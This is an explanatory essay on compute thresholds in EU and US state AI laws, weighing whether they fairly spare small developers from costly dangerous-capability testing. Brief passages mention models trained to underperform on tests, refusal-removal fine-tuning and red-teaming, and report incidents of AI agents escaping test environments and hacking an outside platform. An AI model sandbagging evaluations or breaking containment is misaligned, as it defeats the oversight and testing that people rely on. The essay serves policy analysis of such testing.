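# Compute thresholds as an exemption for small AI developers from capability testing

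## What a compute threshold exempts, and whom

A compute threshold is a legal line based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the line have certain duties that developers of models below it do not. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such thresholds since 2024, and all four set them high enough that only very large training runs cross them. One motive was to spare small developers. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, list "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one aim.

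The obvious alternative to a threshold is a rule that every developer test every model for dangerous capabilities, whatever the model's size. Compared with that rule, a threshold seems to spare developers below it a lot of work. How much depends on what developers above it have to do, and the four laws differ. The European law requires tests, while the three American laws require the largest companies to publish summaries of their own risk assessments.

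### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use Nvidia's A100 chip to illustrate the difference between this total and a chip's speed. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a decade to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

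For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from, often short words or parts of words. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to correct that parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active fraction counts. Training a model with 70 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just under two thirds of the European threshold of 10^25 and about 6% of the American one. The same model would need about 24 trillion tokens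 to reach the European threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which is a large part of the measure's appeal to regulators.

Laws and researchers differ on what to count toward the total. The three state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital of the EU AI Act adds the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. They found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers repeat it so often on the same model that measuring it each time is impractical. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so their narrower count would leave out some large gains in capability that take little compute. Their figures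 date from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computer systems. The evaluator wants to know the most the model can do, not how it usually behaves.

Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities in several ways. Question sets test for dangerous knowledge, such as whether a model can spot the mistake in a virology protocol. In agentic tasks, evaluators give the model tools and a simulated environment, such as a practice computer network, and record whether it completes an attack by itself. In red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, specialists try to get harmful help that the model's safeguards should block. Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without.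 Evaluators can also repeat these tests after fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals or add specialist knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their trained parameters.

The laws direct these tests at rare and severe harms. In all three states, a "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The European code of practice adds harmful manipulation to a similar list, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving.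 Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

### What the four laws require above the line

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Duty to test? | Main duties above the line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, at any revenue | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
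| California SB 53 | 10^26 | No | All developers: brief transparency report, incident reports. Above $500 million in revenue: published safety framework, summaries of own risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | As in California, with faster incident reports and, for large developers, a state filing and a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | No | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

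Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers of such models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers may do this work in-house. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes a stricter commitment in the Act's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or the company cannot find a qualified expert.

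The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) noted in the regulatory news service MLex that the compute threshold reflects the technology of 2023 and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. In late August, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the threshold as 10^25.

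Each American law sets two thresholds. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. When a frontier developer below the revenue threshold releases a model, it need only publish a website and a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

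Large developers must write a safety framework that includes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They must then publish summaries of their assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. No statute specifies which tests to run, but each requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework promises tests is legally required to run them. In New York and Illinois, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

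Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor examines the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. The auditor might find that a company had skipped tests its framework promised, but has no duty to run any. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as the first state mandate for independent third-party audits of frontier developers, and CSIS lists it as a compulsory form of third-party evaluation. It is easy to misread the audit as a test of the model.

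New York's law has changed most. An earlier version covered models whose training compute cost at least $100 million and, separately, models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation reports that legislators replaced both provisions with California's wording in March 2026. Legislators also dropped an early requirement for third-party evaluation after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027.

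In Europe, a startup with modest revenue avoids an obligation to test its models if it stays below 10^25 FLOP. If it stays below 10^26 FLOP in California, it avoids publishing a short notice, reporting incidents and following some whistleblower protection rules, but it would not have to test its models above that threshold either. The claim that thresholds save small developers the cost of testing therefore applies directly to the European law. In the American states, it can apply only to a testing mandate that legislators have not passed.

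### What "safe harbor" means

In this debate, a safe harbor is the assurance that a developer who stays below the compute threshold has none of the duties that come with crossing it. To qualify, the developer only has to calculate how much compute it used. It doesn't have to show that the model is harmless or get an official's approval.

The assurance covers only those duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. CSIS says the basic duties start at 10^23 FLOP. A low compute total also does not protect a developer from an ordinary lawsuit if its model causes harm. In Europe the assurance is also incomplete, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic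 risk.

All four laws also limit these duties to general models, so a model trained for a single domain, such as protein design, is exempt no matter how much compute its training used.

Lawyers and researchers attach the phrase "safe harbor" to other arrangements too, and three of them are easy to confuse with this one.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can rebut this by demonstrating that the model falls short of the most advanced models. That requires evidence about capabilities, so the provider has probably already paid for some of the testing that a safe harbor would have spared it. The state laws don't allow this rebuttal, so a general model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if it is mediocre.

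A liability shield rewards developers for meeting requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February and separate from the audit law, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers don't have to do anything similar to qualify for the compute safe harbor, which removes duties before any harm occurs rather than limiting lawsuits afterwards.

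Outside researchers who test AI models also want legal protection, which many of them call a safe harbor. It would guarantee that they won't be sued or lose their accounts for testing in good faith. A safe harbor protects the people who do the testing, and it would be just as useful for models above the compute threshold.

### Who counts as small

A small developer is a startup, academic group, nonprofit or individual with little money or staff for compliance. The laws treat these developers differently, and some well-funded organizations are also called "small."

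A *startup* is a young company funded largely by investors, and it may have no compliance staff. Many startups adapt another company's model instead of training their own, so it matters whose compute counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach that level. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". On a plain reading, this excludes a startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model. The Illinois definition lacks those words and is less clear.

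An academic group relies on grants and usually publishes what it builds. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Illinois has no equivalent clause. The European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

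An *open-source publisher* releases a model for anyone to download and modify, and can be a hobbyist or a trillion-dollar company. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the EU's documentation duties, but a chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows no such exception for evaluation, incident reporting or cybersecurity above the compute threshold. In the three states, making a frontier model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it, so releasing the weights publicly requires the usual transparency report.

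A *small team with large funding* may have a few dozen employees and several hundred million dollars, so it can afford both evaluators and a training run past either compute threshold. It still falls in the lighter category under the American revenue test, which counts sales and not capital. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion and sold nothing would owe only the short notice and the other basic duties, unless it belonged to a corporate group whose combined revenue exceeded $500 million. Under the European law, neither funding nor revenue matters, and the same team would have to test any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

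## The argument for testing only models above the line

Defenders of compute thresholds compare them with a universal evaluation duty, the rule that every model be tested. They argue that such a duty would waste money on harmless models and fall hardest on the developers least able to pay. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability evaluations are expensive and slow.
2. The expense weighs most on small developers.
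3. General models trained with less compute than the threshold are very unlikely to be dangerous.
4. Developers know a model's training compute before they train it, and can measure it cheaply.
5. A rule that tests only models above the threshold therefore avoids most of the cost of universal testing and adds little risk.

Heim and Koessler supply much of the reasoning about compute as a measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, agrees with them on most points and adds a detailed criticism of capability tests as a legal trigger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from October 2024, makes the argument most bluntly. A month earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's present law, and had questioned whether regulation should be based on compute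 at all.

### Support for the premises

The institute's article describes red-teaming and audits as expensive and time-consuming, and gives several reasons. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an evaluator needs specialists and has to handle information that bears on national security. No standard method exists, so evaluators choose their own. It is also much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, so there is no obvious point at which to stop testing. Transformer predicts that compulsory tests of every new model would be "a death knell for many startups". It doesn't estimate the cost of the tests, which depends heavily on how thorough they have to be.

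The second premise depends on the cost of testing staying fixed while the cost of training grows with the model. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and experimental runs. If a set of tests cost $500,000, it would add 7% to the computing bill at the European threshold and 0.7% at the American one. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the same tests would cost about seven times as much as the computing, which would be about $70,000 at the same rate.

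A threshold exempts small developers only while they stay below it, and a fixed threshold gets cheaper to cross over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Transformer expected only "a handful of the largest AI developers" to have to comply, but it assumed the threshold would slowly rise, and the European threshold has not risen. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, though one company may account for many of them.

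The claim that models below the line are safe depends on a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Researchers have measured the link between compute and loss closely enough to write it as a formula, called a scaling law. The other two links are less exact. The institute's article cites GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

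Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". For example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler still think a crude proxy is good enough to screen out models that are "highly unlikely" to cause large-scale harm.

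The institute's article argued against a lower threshold because smaller general models had not yet posed extreme risks. That judgment depends on when it was made, since no known model had then passed 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed to Anthropic's December 2026 report that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A reply noted that the statement covers only most of the models Anthropic released that year, so the strongest may have used more. Even so, a model at or below 10^26 FLOP is not a "frontier model" under the three state laws, however capable it is.

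The best-supported premise is that developers can estimate compute in advance, as they already do to plan their budgets. Cloud companies bill by chip-hours, so an outsider can check the total without seeing the model. Capabilities are hard to know until the model exists, so a developer subject to a capability threshold might spend its whole training budget before learning whether the law applied to it.

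The institute's article says that the industry has no standard for counting compute and that companies may find "creative ways" to stay under a limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also says that thresholds can spare smaller developers, but that their practicality depends on how the accounting is done. Heim and Koessler argue that the details of the method hardly matter, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. This is convincing for a company whose model is ten times over the line, but a startup just below it could gain or lose its exemption depending on whether the count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

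### A filter in two stages

In the design these defenders share, a developer first adds up its planned training compute. If the total is below the threshold, the developer doesn't have to test. If it is above, the developer must evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities, and regulators restrict the model only if the results justify it, not merely because it is large. Heim and Koessler would let a few precautions, such as strong security during training, depend on compute alone, provided that developers can drop any that prove unnecessary.

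Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A compute threshold can misclassify a model in two ways. It can require testing for a model that poses no serious danger, or exempt a dangerous one. In the first case, the model passes the capability test and the developer loses only time and money. Testing can't correct the second error because the exempt model is never tested, and the regulator may not learn of the mistake until someone uses the model to do harm.

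To keep both errors tolerable, Heim and Koessler propose matching duties to the precision of the measure that triggers them. A crude measure such as compute should trigger cheaper and less final duties, while a more precise one such as tested capability can trigger costlier ones. They add that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. If evaluations are as expensive as stated in the first premise, this principle favors a high threshold for testing, with lighter duties such as notification below it, but it doesn't justify leaving all models below the threshold unexamined.

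David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has used the same reasoning to argue against a threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he objected to a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, because its line of 10^25 FLOP would in time cover much smaller startups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that line about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Sparing small developers is a reason to have a line, but it is always a reason to raise the line too, so the only way to decide where to stop is to estimate the danger.

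Transformer proposed a procedure for moving the line. Regulators would set it between the compute used for GPT-4, then among the largest models, and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the line, and if they found nothing dangerous, regulators would raise the line. The reasoning is that if the most capable models cannot do something dangerous, weaker ones probably cannot either.

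A clean result for the models above the line is therefore evidence about all the untested models below it. A bad result removes that evidence and much of the reason to assume that the next tier down is safe. When Transformer wrote, it judged that chatbots gave little more help with weapons or cyberattacks than a Google search. It was concerned with the first appearance of dangerous capabilities, and deliberately left open whether thresholds should fall as those capabilities spread to smaller models. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that by November 2026, dozens of recent incidents had involved models that escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The question Transformer left open now needs an answer, at least for cybersecurity.

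### When a test is worth its cost

How unlikely does danger have to be before skipping the test makes sense? Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, d the chance that testing prevents the harm, H the harm in dollars, and C the cost of the test. Without a test, the expected loss is p × H. With a test, society pays C for certain, and still suffers the harm if the model is dangerous and the test fails to prevent it. Testing is the cheaper choice when

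C + p × (1 − d) × H < p × H

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × H from both sides leaves the break-even rule:

p × d × H > C

A test's expected benefit equals its cost when p = C / (d × H), where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, C is the cost of the test, d is the chance that the test prevents the harm if the model is dangerous, and H is the size of the harm. As an illustration, if a test costs $500,000 and has an even chance of preventing a harm of $1 billion, the level of property damage that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk, then p = 500,000 / (0.5 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.001, or 0.1%. With these numbers, the test is worth its cost if more than one in a thousand similar models is dangerous.

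The table keeps the same C and d and varies the other two. Its last three columns give the expected harm prevented minus the cost of the test.

| Harm (H) | Break-even p | If p = 1% | If p = 0.1% | If p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | $0 | −$450,000 | −$495,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | +$4.5 million | $0 | −$450,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | +$49.5 million | +$4.5 million | $0 |

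Phrases such as "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely" could describe any of these three probabilities. At a harm of $1 billion, a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous is clearly worth testing, and one with a 0.01% chance clearly isn't. An estimate of p for an untested model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to change whether the test is worthwhile. Skipping a worthwhile test can also cost many times as much as running a needless one.

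The other quantities also depend on judgment. H is the expected harm from an untested dangerous model, which may never be misused. If only one in a hundred such models led to a $1 billion disaster, H would be $10 million and the break-even chance would rise to 10%. H is probably higher for an open-weight model than for a similar model kept on a company's own servers, because the developer cannot withdraw it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a lower threshold for open-weight models for this reason.

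The value of d depends on three conditions: the test finds the capability, the developer acts on the result, and the harm does not happen anyway through another model. If the chances of these are 80%, 70% and 90%, d is about 0.5. The institute's article lists several ways in which tests go wrong: a model may have seen the questions in training, small changes in wording can alter its score, and a developer might train it to underperform. All of these lower d, and so weaken the case for testing large models as much as the case for testing small ones.

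C should include whatever society loses because of the requirement. Transformer warns that startups will give up. If a testing duty had a one-in-five chance of making a developer abandon a harmless model worth $10 million to its users, the expected cost would rise from $500,000 to about $2.4 million, and the break-even chance would rise to about 0.5%. The rule does not determine who should pay. A test can be well worth its cost to the public and still be more than an academic group can afford, which is as much a reason to subsidize the test as to skip it.

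An average can also mislead, because a few models may carry much of the risk. Suppose there are 1,000 models below the threshold, and their average chance of being dangerous is 0.01%. Testing them all would cost $500 million and prevent an expected $50 million of harm. But if 20 of the models account for half of the total risk, perhaps because their compute is close to the threshold or their training is unusually efficient, testing those 20 would cost $10 million and prevent an expected $25 million of harm. Testing some models below the threshold can therefore be worthwhile even when testing all of them is not, if a regulator has a way to identify the riskier ones.

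### California's exemption is provisional

The California legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may be needed at that time (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). In terms of the break-even rule, legislators judged that p was low enough in 2025 but might not stay that low.

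The finding creates no duty, and the annual review that the law requires may not address it. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, with the stated aim of keeping them in line with the frontier of AI development. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold suits these criteria well. But if the frontier moves up while smaller models become dangerous, updating the definitions to follow the frontier would tend to raise the threshold further above those models. Covering them would take the additional legislation that the finding mentions.

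In an April 2025 commentary, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) urged California to provide for updates to its compute threshold. It warned that a threshold could cover models it shouldn't, miss models it should cover, or both. Better algorithms, distillation and the growing use of compute when a model answers questions could make models below the threshold worth including. In principle, the EU can respond faster, because the European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation.

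The first pressure to revisit the California law came from an incident involving a large company. OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The gap was in the law's definition of a reportable incident and had nothing to do with compute. Newsom's proposals in November 2026 went further. He recommended baseline safety standards and independent oversight for all AI developers, along with independent testing throughout training and deployment, Newsroom America reports. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. If the testing requirement also applies to all developers, it would end the exemption for small ones.

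### Is testing every model the only alternative?

Transformer says that measuring danger directly, as critics of compute thresholds want, would require costly evaluations "on every new AI model". In June 2026 Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, researchers who have both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about the thresholds in public posts. Achiam argued that dropping them need not mean heavy tests for every model. Shavit defended them as protection for smaller models.

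Achiam is right that there are more than two options. A law could require a brief screening test from every developer and a full evaluation only from those whose models do badly on it. By the break-even rule, a $5,000 screen with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $1 billion harm would be worth running on any model with more than a 0.005% chance of being dangerous. A law could also keep the compute threshold and add other criteria. Versions of SB 1047 would have covered models above a certain amount of compute, models above a certain cost, and models with capabilities similar to those the compute threshold was meant to catch. Transformer, which presents the choice most starkly, also suggests adding criteria to cover models the threshold misses, though it admits this is "a bit of a fudge".

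The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that regulators should use different types of threshold for different purposes, but disagreed about what role compute should play.

Shavit's concern still applies to most of the substitutes. A rule that requires heavy testing for only some models needs a way to choose them, and if the tests come before release, the choice has to be made early and at little cost. The number of users and the harm a model has already done are known only after release. Under a clause that covers models "similar" in capability to large ones, a startup has to judge how capable its model is, and it may have to pay for some of the tests to find out. This could bring back part of the cost that the threshold removed for developers near the frontier, though those far below it could often tell easily that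 the clause doesn't cover their models.

Regulators don't have to choose between a compute filter and heavy tests for everyone, because they could require a cheap check for models below the line. Still, Newsom's recommendations show that broad testing is a serious proposal. The argument for a filter makes a good case against requiring every small developer to run the full set of evaluations that a frontier company runs. It makes a much weaker case for requiring nothing of a model just below the line, because skipping a cheap check saves a small developer far less than skipping the full set.

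## What capability testing costs a small developer

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can cost less than $5,000 or more than $1 million, depending on which tests the developer has to run. Automated tests are cheap, especially for small models. Expert work, paperwork and trials with human participants are expensive, and cost nearly as much for a small model as for a large one. The claim that testing burdens small developers most is therefore much stronger for tests that need experts or human participants than for automated tests.

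### Automated tests

Question sets cost little to run because software administers the questions and usually grades the answers. Agentic tests cost more because each task takes many steps and the evaluator pays for each step. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects published prices for both.

| Test | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | Questions in 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 |
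| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | General assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

None of these tests measures how much a model can help with weapons, but automated tests for dangerous capabilities use the same formats, and evaluators pay for the same model use and chip time. Costs range widely because the models, the software around them and the amount of text they may produce differ. A small developer's costs will usually be near the bottom of these ranges. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, cost $15 per million input tokens, while the much lighter Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

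The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine agentic tests, or roughly $4,400 per model. It ran each test only once, and results vary between runs. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running every test eight times would cost about $36,000 per model. Consistency matters less for dangerous capabilities than for commercial products, because an attacker may need only one success. But repeated runs also catch successes that a single run would miss.

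### Getting the model's best performance

Evaluators try different prompts, tools and supporting software to get a model's best performance. According to Hugging Face, a project called Exgentic spent $22,000 comparing such setups and found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. Spending more did not reliably improve the results. In a web browsing test, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171.

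Removing a model's refusals adds the cost of fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* estimates the computing cost of fine-tuning at around $10,000, compared with around $10 million for training from scratch. These are order-of-magnitude figures for models in general, and a small model would probably cost less.

Expert time costs more than any of this computing. The most detailed public estimate comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules for large models, in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It assumed that the developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need five extra staff for three months: two expert red-teamers at about €425,000 a year each, and three legal and operations staff at €200,000 a year each. Their wages for the three months would total about €362,500.

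The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation would add about €101,000. This covers ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, a flat fee of €30,000, the developer's own staff time and an allowance for a 10% chance of having to repeat the evaluation. The estimate used San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society said were usually two to three times those in the EU, so a European startup could pay much less for its own staff. But it assumed that the developer already had a red-teaming program, which a startup or academic group may not have.

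The test material can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a cybersecurity test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive said that information about one such vulnerability could cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million to build, although the evaluator could use it on many models until the vulnerabilities became public.

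### Trials with people

Question sets measure what a model knows, but measuring whether it helps someone carry out a dangerous task takes an uplift study with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of asking novices to simulate the main steps in a biological attack.

The largest public laboratory trial of this kind shows how much work such a trial takes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants worked on harmless tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

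Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $450,000, not counting laboratory space, materials, staff or bonuses.

Even a trial of this size was inconclusive. Only 5.2% of participants with AI access completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two newer models came out during the trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both. If a developer had to complete such a trial before every release, its model could be out of date before the trial produced a result.

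Trials on computers need fewer people and no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten participants without a science background, who answered written questions over two months. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding tasks. These trials cost less, but they cannot show whether someone could do the physical work.

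### Estimates of compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs under the EU AI Act vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites estimates that a compliance assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500 per AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system and another of up to 17% of a system's total cost.

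The €7,500 and 17% figures date from 2021, when the draft Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They cover the cost of regulating particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and are little help in estimating the cost of testing a general model for dangerous capabilities.

Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) objected that the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment had calculated compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value. Under that method, a company with a tenth of the sales has a tenth of the costs, so the calculation could never show that small firms face higher costs relative to their sales. Intellera instead modeled a company with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue, which is still far larger than many startups.

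The Future Society's estimate is more relevant because it covers general-purpose models and includes the cost of evaluations. But it is based on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, not the final Act. The Future Society chose that draft because it was the strictest version then under negotiation and would give an upper bound.

The best-known estimate for a US state bill is for a version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators later rewrote. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $100 an hour, the first year would cost between $107,000 and $281,000. This is weak evidence because the models had no records of actual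 compliance. Even the highest figure is less than 0.3% of the $100 million training-cost threshold for models covered by that version of the bill.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) relied on the same cost floor when it wrote that SB 1047 would not create "exorbitant costs for startups" because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill, which was later vetoed, would have required risk assessments and, from 2028, outside audits.

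Current state laws require much less of small companies. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers can put the required notice in a system card, a document companies often publish with a new model. The notice should take little extra work for a company that already writes system cards.

### Which costs grow with the model

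The Future Society's figures make it possible to separate costs that stay fixed from costs that grow with training compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 |

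Training compute rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the total cost rises by only about 70%. Documentation and quality management cost the same for every model. Internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The cost of external evaluation grows fastest because The Future Society expected the largest models to need a longer procedure and to fail the first attempt 90% of the time. It chose these growth rates by judgment, with advice from experts, rather than measuring them in practice.

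Under the same assumptions, testing a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would still cost more than €700,000. The Future Society did not apply them to models that small, and a developer could reasonably do less testing on a weak model. But unless a rule allows this, the developer would still have to pay most of that cost.

Outside reviews of a company's safety practices also have fixed costs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists management time, legal work and reviewers' fees as costs, and warns that some of them do not fall when the review is narrower, so smaller companies may be unable to afford one. The cost of trials with people is also mostly fixed, because the number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect, not on the size of the model.

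Automated tests cost less to run on smaller models, which need less computing, and their cost also falls over time. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year, but adds that running a model with the same capabilities soon becomes much cheaper. A small developer whose model is a year behind the leaders can therefore run the same tests for less than the leaders paid.

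### Testing as a share of the training bill

Suppose that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. In an hour it performs

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations

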